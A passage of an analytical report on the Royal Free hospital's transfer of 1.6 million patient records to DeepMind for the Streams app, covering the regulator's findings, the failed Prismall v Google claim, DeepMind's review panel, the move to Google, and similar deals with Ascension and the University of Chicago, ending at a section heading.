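An undertaking is a formal promise and not one of the ICO's statutory powers. The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000, and gave no reason in its announcement for not doing so. The law firm Mishcon de Reya pointed out the contrast in *Significant data breach leads to an undertaking, not a fine* (2017). A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* offers the likeliest explanation. A fine required a breach likely to cause substantial damage or substantial distress, and the firm found it hard to see how this one could qualify. The records had gone to a secure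 data centre, and there was no evidence that any patient had come to harm. On this reading, the lack of a fine is weak evidence of how serious the ICO thought the breaches were. The ICO also let the hospital keep using the data in Streams while it made the changes.

### Why the ICO faulted the hospital and not DeepMind

The ICO made no finding against DeepMind. Under the 1998 Act, controllers had to follow the eight principles, while processors answered mainly to the controller through their contract. Denham told the trust that its relationship with DeepMind was "one of a data controller to a data processor" and that the trust had retained its responsibilities throughout.

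A&O Shearman's lawyers defended this conclusion and called DeepMind's involvement, in many ways, "a red herring". They argued that most of the failings would have been the same if the hospital had built and tested the app itself, because it would still have needed to tell patients and testing would still not have been direct care. Hughes's account of the hospital ordering deletions and approving updates to the app is also consistent with DeepMind working to the hospital's instructions.

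The argument works well for the first and sixth principles, because only the hospital had a relationship with the patients and could tell them what it was doing. It is weaker for the other two. A hospital testing its own software has no need to send 1.6 million records to another company, and both parties to a contract are responsible if it has too few controls. Caldicott's panel noticed in October 2016 that parts of the agreement read like a deal between two controllers, each with its own purposes. A&O Shearman answered that nobody had suggested DeepMind had done anything with the data except what the hospital asked. That addresses the company's conduct, but the panel objected to what the contract would have allowed.

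The only formal finding was against the Royal Free, an NHS hospital, although most of the public anger had been about Google. Any accountability on DeepMind's side was voluntary. DeepMind stressed that the findings were "about the Royal Free" but said it had to reflect on its own actions too. It admitted that it had underestimated the NHS's rules on patient data and had focused more on what doctors wanted than on being answerable to patients and the public. "We got that wrong, and we need to do better," it wrote.

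The law has since moved closer to what the critics wanted. The General Data Protection Regulation, which applied from 25 May 2018, gives processors direct duties, notably on security, and lets regulators fine them. But the controller must still find a legal basis and inform patients. A developer that took DeepMind's role today and followed the hospital's instructions would probably still avoid the most serious findings.

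### The Linklaters audit and the clinician's conscience

To meet the fourth term of the undertaking, the trust engaged the law firm Linklaters, which reported on 17 May 2018. The trust announced that its use of Streams was lawful and complied with data protection law. The auditors found that DeepMind used patient information only to provide Streams, under the hospital's direction, and found no reason to doubt the security of the records.

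These findings concern the app as it was in 2018. The ICO had asked for an audit "of the trial", but *Royal Free London publishes findings of legal audit in use of Streams* (King, 2018), DeepMind's post on the report, described the task as auditing the hospital's "current data processing arrangements". medConfidential found a statement in the report that Linklaters had excluded any historical review of issues that arose before its appointment. Linklaters therefore did not say why the hospital had needed to send 1.6 million records. The group also asked why DeepMind still held data on more than a million past patients whom it would never help. Linklaters explained that the hospital's computers could not yet supply one patient's record on demand, which it described as a temporary problem. medConfidential said the data covered eight years per patient, which is hard to reconcile with Hughes's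 evidence about deletions. The group and Linklaters were closer on the non-binding memorandum of January 2016, which Linklaters advised the trust to end.

Although Linklaters had set the history aside, it did argue that the trust had not breached the duty of confidence by testing Streams. It gave three reasons. First, a disclosure is not a breach if it would not trouble the conscience of a reasonable health professional, a test the firm drew mainly from *Source Informatics*, a case about the sale of prescription data. Second, a breach requires some detriment to the patient. Third, testing counts as providing care if its sole purpose is to provide care eventually. If this theory was right, the ICO's 2017 finding of unlawfulness had lost its main basis.

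Denham asked Caldicott for her opinion in a letter of 9 August, *Common law duty of confidentiality and the Royal Free London* (Denham, 2018). Denham said she knew of no guidance on how hospitals introducing technology such as Streams could avoid breaching confidence.

Caldicott replied twelve days later that she fundamentally disagreed with the audit. The National Data Guardian (2018) argued that the test is what the patient would reasonably expect, not what the clinician's conscience allows. *Source Informatics* concerned anonymised information and was decided before the Human Rights Act came into force. Later judges had asked instead what a reasonable person in need of the treatment would think of the disclosure. She also rejected the view that patients must show detriment, because interference with their reasonable expectation of privacy is enough. On testing, she repeated what she had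 told the trust in February 2017, that any contribution Streams made to care was "limited and secondary to the purpose of the data transfer" until doctors could rely on it.

She also returned to proportionality, because Streams used data on a very large number of people to help relatively few. She suggested it might be closer to "risk stratification for case finding", in which a health service searches a whole population's records to find people likely to need help.

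Linklaters' test lets a hospital decide privately that its purpose is good, while Caldicott's requires it to consider what patients have been led to expect, which usually means telling them. Her test is harder to apply, since most patients have no settled expectations about hospital software. But under Linklaters' test, a hospital could in good conscience have done exactly what the Royal Free did and told nobody, which seems a strong reason to reject it.

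Caldicott conceded that only the courts could rule on the common law. Judges later considered the same records, but under a related area of law, misuse of private information. Both sides agreed that the test was what a reasonable person in the patient's position would expect.

### How the ICO closed the case

In July 2019 the ICO accepted that the trust had done everything the undertaking required and said it had "no further outstanding concerns regarding the current processing" in Streams. This statement covered only current processing, so the 2017 findings still stood. The following month, the National Data Guardian said she would work with the ICO on clearer advice for hospitals testing new technology. About four months after the case closed, the hospital stopped using Streams to detect kidney injury, the purpose for which it had sent DeepMind the records. It had stopped using the app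 entirely by 31 January 2023.

There is some later evidence on whether the episode improved the hospital's habits. The ICO's *Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust Data protection audit report* (2024) rated the trust "reasonable", the second of four grades, in all three areas it checked: governance, the management of information risks, and the handling of one-off requests for data. It made 35 recommendations, one urgent and 20 high priority.

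Two of the weaknesses resemble the failings of 2015. The trust did not regularly check all its processors, so it could not be sure that they were keeping to their contracts. It also had no robust process for reviewing impact assessments, either periodically or when a project's purposes changed. These failings are less serious than signing a deal before assessing it, and the ICO praised the plain-language video in the trust's privacy notice. But supervision of contractors was still a weak point nearly seven years after the undertaking. The trust had agreed to the audit, which was conducted remotely and did not cover Streams, by then out of use. The ICO later followed up.

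### The patients' claim against Google

The regulators had dealt with the hospital. Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free, sued Google UK and DeepMind on behalf of about 1.6 million people. Mishcon de Reya represented him, and the litigation funder LCM backed the case.

He brought a representative action, in which one person sues for everyone who has "the same interest" in the claim. The others need not sign up or even know about it, which suited this case because most of those affected had no idea that DeepMind had held their records. But courts normally assess damages person by person, which they cannot do in a representative action.

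Prismall first sued in September 2021, under data protection law. Two months later the Supreme Court decided *Lloyd v Google*, a similar claim on behalf of about four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had allegedly tracked. Richard Lloyd sought a uniform sum for each user's loss of control over their data. The court held that the 1998 Act compensated people only for material damage or distress, and that the facts common to all four million did not show that any one of them was entitled to damages. Prismall dropped his claim in January 2022 and in April began another for misuse of private information, a tort for which courts can compensate loss of control in itself.

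A claimant in this tort must first show a reasonable expectation of privacy in the information, and trivial intrusions do not qualify. The court then weighs that expectation against any competing interest of the defendant. Prismall's lawyers accepted that the 1.6 million patients had the same interest only if each of them had a realistic claim. They therefore left out everything that made some patients' cases stronger than others, so Google needed only to show that the weakest possible case would fail.

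Williams described that weakest case in eleven points. The patient visits a Royal Free hospital once, about nothing sensitive, and leaves without seeing a clinician. The receptionist records a name, part of an address and little or nothing about the complaint. The patient has made the visit public, perhaps on social media. DeepMind stores the record securely for up to 12 months before it is needed, nobody opens it, and the patient suffers no distress. Williams concluded that such a person had no realistic prospect of showing a reasonable expectation of privacy, or of winning more than nominal damages. In May 2023 she struck out the whole claim, before Google had filed a defence.

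Parts of that scenario were fairly common. Hughes said people often registered at accident and emergency and left without being seen. But Linklaters had found that the records contained an average of more than 100 messages per patient, each logging an event such as an admission or a test result. The typical patient therefore had far more at stake than the imaginary one the court used to decide the claim.

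Timothy Pitt-Payne, Prismall's barrister, argued that anything recorded between doctor and patient is always private, except when used for direct care. Williams rejected this, partly because it would turn every trivial mistake, such as a bland hospital letter sent to the wrong address, into a potential infringement of privacy rights. She also asked how a fractured ankle that someone had already tweeted about could become private again because a hospital recorded it.

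The Court of Appeal agreed in December 2024. Sharp, Davies and Dingemans (2024), in *Prismall v Google UK Ltd*, held that there will "normally be a reasonable expectation of privacy" in identifiable medical notes, but not in every case. To show that patients make their treatment public, Google's lawyers had produced a newspaper interview in which Prismall described his liver transplant to encourage football fans to join the organ donor register. The judges said that relying on such altruism was "not an attractive" argument when Google had taken large quantities of patient data for its own commercial purposes without patients' knowledge or consent.

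That description goes further than the regulators' findings. Denham had treated DeepMind as the hospital's processor, and Williams had seen nothing to contradict Hughes's evidence that DeepMind used the records only for Streams, though no trial settled the matter.

### What the courts said about testing

The litigation produced the best explanation so far of why the records were transferred so early. The hospital already had a data feed to University College London from an earlier project on kidney injury, and found it more efficient to redirect that feed to DeepMind than to replace it. Hughes added that the parties had expected Streams to be ready sooner. Williams observed that the timing seemed "largely a matter of convenience". She accepted that loading records into an app shortly before launch would be direct care, because the app could not work without them. But she thought it arguable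 that a transfer about 16 months before launch, under a contract with broader purposes, was not direct care.

Williams disagreed with the NDG, Caldicott, about testing. Hughes estimated that clinicians had opened the records of only 200 to 300 patients, all under the kidney team's care at the time, to compare Streams with the hospital's existing systems. The other records were loaded but not opened. Williams held that this use was "clearly an aspect of direct care" and that Caldicott had relied on a blanket proposition. The estimate also helps to explain the ICO's statement that DeepMind had processed 1.6 million records for testing, a figure that covers all the records DeepMind held, including those nobody opened.

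Williams's conclusion deserves some caution because she was deciding whether the case should go to trial, on written evidence from a Google employee whom nobody had cross-examined. Hughes told her that the tests were not about refining the app's design or functionality. In 2016, however, the hospital had told the NDG that this was their focus, and Williams did not discuss that account when she ruled on the tests. Sharp and colleagues declined to define the limits of direct care because they could dismiss the appeal without doing so. No appeal court has therefore yet answered the question that divided the NDG, the ICO and Linklaters.

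### Redress when each person's loss is small

Prismall's lawyers never said what the loss of control was worth. At a hypothetical £50 each, the group would have been owed £80 million, but no one would hire a lawyer to recover £50. Although group claims exist for such cases, the Court of Appeal held that one for misuse of private information "is always going to be very difficult to bring". Patients no longer have the same interest if the claim relies on their individual circumstances, but without those circumstances it may be too trivial to count.

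Prismall's lawyers might have saved part of the case by narrowing it to two groups of patients. Google's successful arguments did not appear to apply to patients in the hospital's radiology system or to those whose GPs had sent blood samples to the hospital. The appeal judges asked whether Prismall wanted to continue for these groups alone, but his barrister, Pitt-Payne, did not request this. Google's barrister suggested that a class that small would not be worth the cost of suing, though the judges said they could not tell whether that was true.

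Patients can still sue individually in principle, and both sides accepted that such claims might succeed if brought in time. However, English law generally allows six years for a claim of this kind, and the transfer took place in 2015. In *Lloyd*, the Supreme Court had suggested another option, in which a representative action establishes only that the company broke the law and each person claims damages afterwards. Nobody proposed this in Prismall's case, and Williams thought it would have been uneconomic. A funder has little reason to pay for a first stage that wins no money.

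*End of the road for representative information law claims* (5 Essex Chambers, 2025) concluded that the decision had probably ended this type of case. Any change is now a matter for Parliament, which, as the Supreme Court noted in *Lloyd v Google LLC*, has created a proper class action only for competition law. Hausfeld's *Prismall v Google* argues that extending that regime to data protection should be reconsidered. Hausfeld acts for claimants and would gain from the change, but its view of the problem is close to that of the judges, who acknowledged how hard it is to get justice in digital cases with very many potential claimants.

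Some claimants have brought complaints about data as competition claims. One Essex Court's *Meta's user damages appeal dismissed by the Court of Appeal* (2026) reports on one such claim, which alleges that Meta abused its dominant position by requiring Facebook users to give up data about their activity elsewhere. Meta failed to rule out "user damages", a remedy based on the value of what the defendant took, which avoids the need to prove each person's loss. The competition argument would be difficult to adapt to a hospital partnership, because it depends on a dominant company imposing terms on its users. The Royal Free's patients had no dealings with DeepMind, and the hospital handed over their records without asking them to accept any terms.

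## DeepMind's independent review panel and the move to Google

The ICO ruled against the Royal Free but not DeepMind, so the company was left to decide for itself how to win back trust. On 3 July 2017, the day of the ruling, it published an apology by Mustafa Suleyman, the founder who had signed the 2015 agreement, and Dominic King, a former NHS surgeon who led the health team. In *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*, Suleyman and King (2017) wrote "We got that wrong" and admitted that the first contract could have been much more detailed and that the company had made a mistake in not publicising the work when it began.

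They also listed what had changed since. DeepMind and the hospital had replaced the contract, and the company now announced its NHS partnerships and published the agreements. It had worked with patient experts and held an open event in September 2016. It had also invited nine outsiders to scrutinise its health work, "long before any regulatory or media criticism". The panel did come first, but only by about two months. DeepMind announced it in February 2016, and *New Scientist* published the Royal Free agreement in April.

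Journalists had needed a freedom of information request to get the 2015 agreement, but by mid-2018 DeepMind's Streams contracts with the Royal Free, Imperial College Healthcare, Taunton and Somerset, and Yeovil were public, with some redactions. From August 2017 DeepMind ran interviews, workshops and a day-long meeting with patients, the public and NHS staff. In 2018 it told the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel that every group had put transparency first, but that they cared less about seeing contracts than about the company's plans and priorities.

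### The Verifiable Data Audit

DeepMind's most original proposal was the Verifiable Data Audit, which Suleyman and Laurie announced in March 2017 in *Trust, confidence and Verifiable Data Audit*. DeepMind already logged each use of hospital data, but a company can alter a log it controls, so the log is poor evidence when the company itself is under suspicion. Under the new scheme, every use of data would add an entry to a ledger recording what the system had used and why, for example that it had checked a blood test against the NHS kidney algorithm.

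The protection came from cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Even a slight change to the data produces a completely different hash. The system would combine the hashes of all the entries in a branching structure called a Merkle tree to produce a single code for the whole ledger. A hospital that had kept yesterday's code could check that today's ledger still contained yesterday's entries, and the check would fail if DeepMind had edited or deleted one. Blockchains, the technology behind Bitcoin, rely on similar codes but use enormous amounts of electricity to get strangers to agree on the record. Here a hospital or national body could do the checking instead. Hospital staff would search the ledger through a website and set alarms for unusual activity, and patient groups might eventually get access too.

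Hashes can show that nobody has tampered with the entries, but proving that every use of the data produced an entry was harder. Suleyman and Laurie acknowledged this problem of "blind spots" and thought that solving it would take mathematical proofs about the software as well as expert inspection of the code and the data centres.

The ledger would not have prevented the Royal Free scandal, because even a perfect log of how DeepMind used the 1.6 million records could not have shown whether DeepMind should have had them. But medConfidential might have been able to use the ledger to find out whether DeepMind had trained AI on the records, because Suleyman and Laurie had suggested using it to tell patient groups whether anyone had run machine learning on a particular dataset.

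DeepMind seems never to have put the audit into use. In *Independent Reviewers*, its July 2017 reply to the panel's first report, DeepMind Health promised to launch the first steps "later this year". In June 2018, King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that the company was "continuing to build" it, and there is no public sign of a working version after that. IF, the design studio that DeepMind hired to help develop the idea, describes its work in *DeepMind Health*. It built prototypes without any patient records and found that people would be overwhelmed by seeing the whole log at once, so it designed a simpler view with more detail on request. The part of its work that hospitals used was a device that read clinicians' NHS identity cards so they could log in to Streams on their own phones.

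### Who chose the reviewers and what they could see

Suleyman picked all nine members of the review panel. None had worked with him before, and many had never met him. They included Richard Horton, the editor of *The Lancet*, the venture capitalist Eileen Burbidge, and Julian Huppert, a former MP whom the other members elected as chair. The first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel explains that they worked unpaid as a mark of independence. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. The panel spent £59,315, and the company agreed to cover the difference.

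The reviewers had more freedom than companies usually allow. They signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement, set their own agenda and could speak to the press at any time. Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing" about these terms. The company's only requirement was an annual report. The reviewers read the contracts without redactions and hired a law firm, a security company that inspected the data centre, ergonomics specialists, and doctors found through the medical royal colleges. DeepMind paid for this work but had no say in whom they hired. By 2018 the reviewers knew of only one similar body, at the digital identity company Yoti.

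The reviewers could only recommend and publish, and DeepMind was free to ignore them. DeepMind also gained some control over the panel as the arrangement became more formal. The reviewers had concluded that unpaid service could not last, because it favoured people whose employers would donate their time. DeepMind agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the rate for an NHS non-executive director. Under the terms in the panel's second report, new members needed the approval of DeepMind's head of applied AI, Suleyman. The reviewers also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report.

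The notice period is an ordinary courtesy and would not have stopped anyone from publishing. Suleyman's veto over new members is more troubling, because it let the company keep critics off the panel.

### The two annual reports

The first report came out on 5 July 2017, two days after the ICO's ruling, and was mostly favourable. The panel's lawyers, Mills & Reeve, advised that DeepMind acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. The security testers found eleven weaknesses, ten of low severity and one of medium severity, and called the overall security of the data centre "excellent". The reviewers criticised the lack of clarity in the 2015 agreement, which DeepMind had already replaced.

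The panel was more worried about public fears of Google. It found no sign that DeepMind shared data with its parent company or intended to, but thought DeepMind had done far too little to explain this to the public. DeepMind replied that it would deal with every security weakness, publish all its future NHS contracts and hold more events with patients.

Critics thought the panel had been too lenient with DeepMind. The reviewers had called for a new way to test software without compromising patients' confidentiality. medConfidential replied that such methods already existed and DeepMind had not used them, and likened the report to a child offering their mother as an alibi. Quartz reported that the reviewers, despite their special access, did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data.

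medConfidential had a point. Once the lawyers had advised that any legal fault in the testing was the hospital's, the reviewers declined to comment on it further, and reviewing the hospital was not their job. As a result, a panel that existed to scrutinise DeepMind never gave an opinion on whether DeepMind should have accepted the records of 1.6 million people. A review that went beyond legal compliance could have asked that question whoever was liable.

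The second report, in June 2018, was tougher. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had recently caused a scandal with its use of Facebook data, and the reviewers were not surprised that people asked how a company so close to Google planned to make money from medicine. They had seen no plan to sell data or use it for advertising, and every contract they reviewed restricted how DeepMind could use it. DeepMind might instead make its profits abroad, use its health work to promote its own name or Google's cloud storage, or treat the work as charity. The company had discussed its thinking with the reviewers but had not decided. The reviewers warned that people would assume a hidden agenda if it said nothing in public.

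DeepMind's independent reviewers asked what would happen to its promises if a new chief executive took over, or if Alphabet, the parent company of both DeepMind and Google, ordered DeepMind to break them. The law would still apply, but many of DeepMind's commitments went further than the law. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind look for ways to make those commitments outlast a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. They also wanted it to specify what data could ever pass to other parts of Alphabet.

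Their third worry was that hospitals would become too dependent on DeepMind's software to leave, giving the company monopoly power. TechCrunch reported that hospitals were getting Streams essentially free for the first five years, a familiar way to win customers who later find it expensive to switch. But DeepMind had built Streams to FHIR, an open standard that lets different health systems exchange data, and planned to make many of its features easy to replace. The reviewers found this encouraging and treated monopoly as a risk to watch.

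DeepMind's work with patients had improved most since the first report, though the panel still wanted a formal plan and a more diverse group of patient advisers. DeepMind was paying the advisers in Marks & Spencer vouchers, which the panel thought disadvantaged the poorest most.

King's reply was weakest on the hardest questions, which concerned DeepMind's business model and its relationship with Alphabet. He said DeepMind was still developing its business model and would share its ideas "once they're further ahead". In the meantime, it wanted to prove that its technology worked and to link at least part of its charges to the benefits. He answered the question about Alphabet by pointing to the contracts, which bound the company to follow the hospitals' instructions. But the reviewers had asked about promises that no contract covered, and he offered nothing to secure those.

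### Google takes over

The question stopped being hypothetical five months later, on 13 November 2018, when Hassabis, Suleyman and King (2018) announced in *Scaling Streams with Google* that the Streams team would join Google and DeepMind would go back to research. They wanted to make Streams an "AI-powered assistant for nurses and doctors everywhere", and they needed Google's size to do it. David Feinberg, an American hospital executive, was about to take over Google's health work.

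The move also ended the panel. A company spokesperson told TechCrunch that the panel was a structure for a UK entity and was "unlikely to be the right structure in the future", now that Streams was part of a global effort. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2019 that members had disagreed with the company over their access to information and their independence. The annual reports contain only faint hints of this. Suleyman and King (2017), in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, wrote that the panel had "full access", and the company later called that access "unrestricted". The reviewers themselves described it as "almost unfettered" in 2017 and only "broad" in 2018.

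Huppert, whose term as chair had ended, defended the move, telling the *Financial Times* that hospitals would keep strict control of the data. The trade association BIIA republished the article as *UK AI group that processes 1.6m NHS patient data*. The ICO expected the measures from its audits to stay in place, according to Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App*.

Others saw the move as a broken promise. In 2016 Suleyman had told The Independent that the Royal Free's data "will never be linked with Google accounts or products". ITPro's *Google swallows DeepMind's health division* cites another statement, in which he said that DeepMind "operates autonomously from Google" and that patient data would never be linked or associated with Google's accounts, products or services. Julia Powles, who had co-written the 2017 study of the Royal Free deal, called the move "trust demolition".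 Phil Booth of medConfidential said that DeepMind's health staff had promised not to give data to Google, so their owners had given Google the staff, "data included".

Booth's account was premature. King told Digital Health that no contracts had moved to Google "at this stage" and that none would without the hospitals' consent. Computer Weekly reported that DeepMind would keep the contracts and the patient data for now.

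By September 2019, five NHS trusts had agreed to move their DeepMind contracts to Google, according to Digital Health's *Google Health ties up data agreements with NHS trusts* (2019). They were the Royal Free, Imperial, Taunton and Somerset, Moorfields Eye Hospital, and University College London Hospitals. The last two had research projects with DeepMind. The Royal Free also decided to run Streams on Google's cloud servers. Yeovil was the only one of the six trusts to leave, saying it did not need the app.

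Google responded to the charge that it had broken a promise by saying that the hospitals had agreed to the transfer and still controlled the data. In the post announcing the completed transfer (DeepMind, 2019), the company said it had taken time to secure the hospitals' "full consent and cooperation" and would use patient data only to help improve care, under the hospitals' instructions. The Royal Free also stressed that it remained the data controller.

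How good this answer is depends on which part of the promise patients had relied on. Some feared that Google would match their medical history with their search history. Nobody has produced evidence that it did, and the Royal Free's 2016 contract restricted combining the records with other data. But Suleyman had also promised to keep the data apart from Google's products and services, and on any ordinary reading, the company broke that part of the promise. After September 2019, Streams was a Google product, and the Royal Free was preparing to run it on a Google service.

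The panel had noticed in June 2018 that DeepMind stated on its website that patient data would "never be connected to Google accounts or services", although its breast-screening research was due to use Google's cloud. The reviewers did not object to the cloud service, which they considered very secure, but urged the company to explain in simple language what "connected" meant.

Powles argued that the promise was "meaningless without a contractual back-up". This overstates the problem with data use, because the contracts limited what the company could do with the records and the hospitals could refuse to transfer those contracts. The criticism is fair about the separation from Google. The Royal Free's original 2015 agreement was with Google UK, and DeepMind was the hospital's contractor only from November 2016 until the transfer in 2019. The promise that Google would stay at a distance was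 made to patients in press statements and on a website. Patients were not party to any contract, and nobody asked them about the 2019 transfer.

### The end of Streams

Google had planned to make Streams a global product but never did. When the contracts moved to Google, only the Royal Free and Imperial were using the app. Taunton had stopped using it after a pilot in 2018 but still transferred its contract, which had two years left. The Royal Free said moving to Google's cloud would let it extend Streams to Barnet Hospital, but about two months later it stopped using the app to detect kidney injury.

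In August 2021 Google confirmed that it was shutting down Streams, which still contained no AI. Olsen reports in *Google pulls the plug on clinician support app Streams* that the Royal Free was by then the last user and its five-year contract was about to end. Google was also breaking up its health division, and Feinberg was leaving to run Cerner, a medical records software company. Google said it had decided to close the app before the reorganisation. It wanted to concentrate on a single tool for clinicians, Care Studio, which searches patients' records and was on trial in American hospitals. The Royal Free kept Streams going for a while longer.

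The panel had worried that hospitals would not be able to leave, but Yeovil and Taunton left without apparent difficulty. Google then withdrew the product.

### What the panel was worth

The panel was more than a publicity exercise. Its reports publicly criticised the company that paid for them, and DeepMind acted on many of the points by publishing its contracts, dealing with the security weaknesses and changing a confusing button in the app. The 2018 report also warned that DeepMind's promises might not survive a decision by Alphabet, which reorganised its health work five months later. When the transfer to Google came, medConfidential and reporters used the panel's words against the company, which they could not have done if the reviewers had signed non-disclosure agreements.

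The criticism of the panel arrangement is that DeepMind accepted the advice that did little to restrict it. Publishing a contract or fixing a server did not limit what Alphabet could do with the business. Explaining how the health unit would make money, or binding its future owners, would have, but DeepMind put the reviewers off on both points. It then closed the panel ten months before the contracts moved to Google, when patients most needed somebody independent to ask what the move meant for their data. The hospitals did their own checks, but they were also customers with an interest in keeping the software or the research going.

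In 2017 the panel considered asking a charitable foundation to pay its members. It thought this would make them more independent, though some people might wonder why a charity should save DeepMind money. Charitable funding would not have prevented DeepMind from ending its cooperation with the reviewers.

The hospitals' contracts suggest a better model for independent review. Google could not take over the contracts until each hospital agreed, and Yeovil was able to refuse. If the contracts had also required an independent panel with a right to see the company's plans for the data, DeepMind would have needed the hospitals' permission to close the panel.

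## Lawful data deals made without telling patients

The Royal Free broke the law, so its case cannot show whether hospitals that share data lawfully keep their patients' trust. Three other deals are better evidence. Ascension, an American hospital chain, gave Google identifiable records under a contractor's agreement. The University of Chicago gave Google records without names for research. I-MED, Australia's largest radiology company, gave scans to an AI developer after removing the details that identified patients. No court or regulator has found any of these transfers unlawful, but all three caused alarm because patients learned only afterwards which company had their records.

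### Google and Ascension

On 11 November 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* revealed that Google was gathering the records of Ascension's patients. The records covered roughly 50 million patients at 2,600 sites in 21 states, according to Elizabeth Warren's office (*Warren, Blumenthal, Cassidy Press Giant Health Systems Provider Ascension on Patient Data-Sharing*, 2020). The two organisations had begun the work, which they called Project Nightingale, in August 2018.

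HIPAA did not require Ascension or Google to tell those patients. Patients receive a general notice of privacy practices, which need not name contractors. Google was Ascension's business associate, so under their contract Ascension could send it identifiable records without asking patients, as long as it sent only the minimum needed for the work. This permission covers building software. Best Lawyers, a legal directory, explained that HIPAA would not require consent for a tool that helps doctors use patients' records, whether the hospital built it or hired another firm to do so.

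An anonymous whistleblower on Project Nightingale told the *Guardian* that many of its roughly 300 staff, half from Google and half from Ascension, were anxious about its secrecy. The data included names, addresses, dates of birth, diagnoses, laboratory results and hospital stays, according to the interview, which The Irish Times republished in *Project Nightingale*. In a later article, quoted in Fox Business's *Google whistleblower writes anonymous Guardian op-ed with concerns over Ascension project*, the whistleblower asked whether patients knew about the transfer and whether they should. Google confirmed to Business Insider that its employees could see identifiable records. In a letter quoted by HealthLeaders, lawmakers cited reports that staff across Google and its parent company, Alphabet, could also download them.

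On the day of the *Journal* story, Ascension (2019) announced that it was moving its systems to Google's cloud, adopting Google's office software and exploring uses of AI, and said that all of this complied with HIPAA. In *Our partnership with Ascension*, Tariq Shaukat, a Google Cloud president, wrote that the work "was not a secret" (Shaukat, 2019). He pointed out that Google had mentioned Ascension on a call with investors in July, and that Ascension had held webinars for staff and briefed its clinical leaders. But patients were unlikely to learn about the work from an investor call, and the other briefings were not for them.

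Google had better answers about what it could do with the data. Feinberg (2019), in *Tools to help healthcare providers deliver better care*, wrote that the average American health system keeps records in 18 separate systems, and that Google was building a single search tool for doctors. Google's engineers developed it on artificial and public data. Ascension individually approved a limited number of engineers who might see real records while setting it up. In December Google (2019) told three senators that it did not pay for the records, that its contract prohibited combining them with people's search or location data, and that no patient information went into the models behind the tool. If all this is right, Google took much less from Ascension's patients than the first reports implied. However, the outside audits that Google cited mainly concerned security.

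Google left several of the senators' questions for Ascension to answer, including how many records Google had received and what was in them. The senators asked Ascension these questions in March 2020. Earlier that year, according to The Wall Street Journal, Ascension had fired an employee who had contacted the press and lawmakers.

The Office for Civil Rights, which enforces HIPAA at the US health department, opened an inquiry within days of the first story. Baxter reported in *Officials launch investigation into Google, Ascension data project* that the office's director, Roger Severino, wanted to know more about "this mass collection of individuals' medical records". In *Project Nightingale investigation documents*, Feathers (2021) asked the department for the questions it had sent the two organisations and their replies. Seven years on, the office does not appear to have announced a result.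 The deal went ahead in the meantime, and Google Workspace advertises that Ascension's whole workforce moved to Google's office software in one weekend. The search tool seems to have been the forerunner of Care Studio, which Google chose to focus on when it closed Streams.

HFMA, an association of hospital finance managers, thought the same contract with an ordinary analytics firm would have been minor news, and that this one drew attention because of Google's history of collecting data without consent. That is probably right, and it is a problem for a law that treats all contractors alike. Schneble, Elger and Shaw argued in *Google's Project Nightingale highlights the necessity of data science ethics review* (2020) that ethics committees should examine such projects. However, a patient sued over the University of Chicago's deal with Google even though it had gone through an ethics committee.

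### What the University of Chicago sent

The Chicago project was research, so it relied on different parts of HIPAA. Judge Rebecca Pallmeyer of the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois described it in *Dinerstein v. Google* (2020). Under a December 2016 agreement, the university sent Google the records of every adult it had treated between January 2010 and June 2016. Google used these and records from the University of California, San Francisco, to train models that predict events such as hospital readmission. Review boards at both universities approved the study without requiring patients' consent.

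HIPAA allows hospitals to share a "limited data set" for research. The hospital removes sixteen identifiers, including names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers and full-face photographs, and the recipient promises not to identify anyone. The hospital may leave in towns, ZIP codes and dates. Safe Harbor, a stricter standard, also requires the hospital to delete every part of a date except the year. The published study called the records "de-identified", but Chicago's, unlike San Francisco's, still contained the dates of patients' treatment and doctors' free-text notes.

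Notes are hard to anonymize because identifying details, such as a job, a relative's name or the accident that brought the patient in, can appear anywhere in them. The complaint against Google relied on a remark that one of the university's senior informatics officers made at a 2017 conference hosted by Google. He said that redacting notes was not enough and that hospitals also had to change details such as a patient's age, yet the agreement with Google provided for sharing ages.

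### How a record without a name can identify someone

Re-identification usually starts with a few facts about a named person. If only one record matches those facts, anyone who has them can read everything else in the record.

Matt Dinerstein, who sued, had stayed in the Chicago hospital twice in June 2015, for a few days each time. He alleged that his phone had sent Google his location throughout. He worried that the dates of his stays could help identify his records. Hypothetically, if the hospital admitted 60 adults a day and a fifth of them stayed exactly three nights, anyone who knew the dates of a patient's three-night stay could narrow the search to 12 records.

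Suppose also that one patient in ten returns within 30 days, with each day equally likely, and that a fifth of these second stays last three nights. The chance that a given one of the other 11 patients also matches his second stay is 1/10 × 1/30 × 1/5, or 1 in 1,500. The chance that at least one of them does is still below 1%. The dates of the two stays are therefore almost certainly enough to identify a single record, even without age, sex or ZIP code.

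Safe Harbor requires removing the day and month, which leaves a searcher looking for any patient with two three-night stays in 2015. The hospital had 21,900 admissions that year, and 4,380 of them lasted three nights. If a tenth of those patients returned within a month and a fifth of the returns lasted three nights, about 88 people would fit the description. Counting patients who returned later in the year would add more. Age and sex would narrow the group, but the search would still be far harder than with full dates.

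Dinerstein did not allege that Google had done any of this, and Google's agreement with the university prohibited it. His complaint cited two studies to show that others could. Latanya Sweeney of Harvard matched newspaper stories about people taken to hospital with records that Washington State had released, and identified the patient in 43% of the cases she tried. These people's accidents had made the news, so the rate for ordinary patients would presumably be lower. In the other study, which Reuters reported in 2018, researchers re-identified 95% of adults from physical activity data of the kind a fitness tracker collects. Neither study used records like Chicago's, and each shows what a researcher trying to re-identify people could do with one dataset.

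Another risk is failing to remove identifiers in the first place. Google planned to publish 100,000 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health, a US government research agency, but cancelled the release after the agency called to stop it. Some of the images still contained details that identified patients. The most recent evidence on this kind of failure, from 2025, comes from the I-MED case in Australia.

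### Why Dinerstein lost twice

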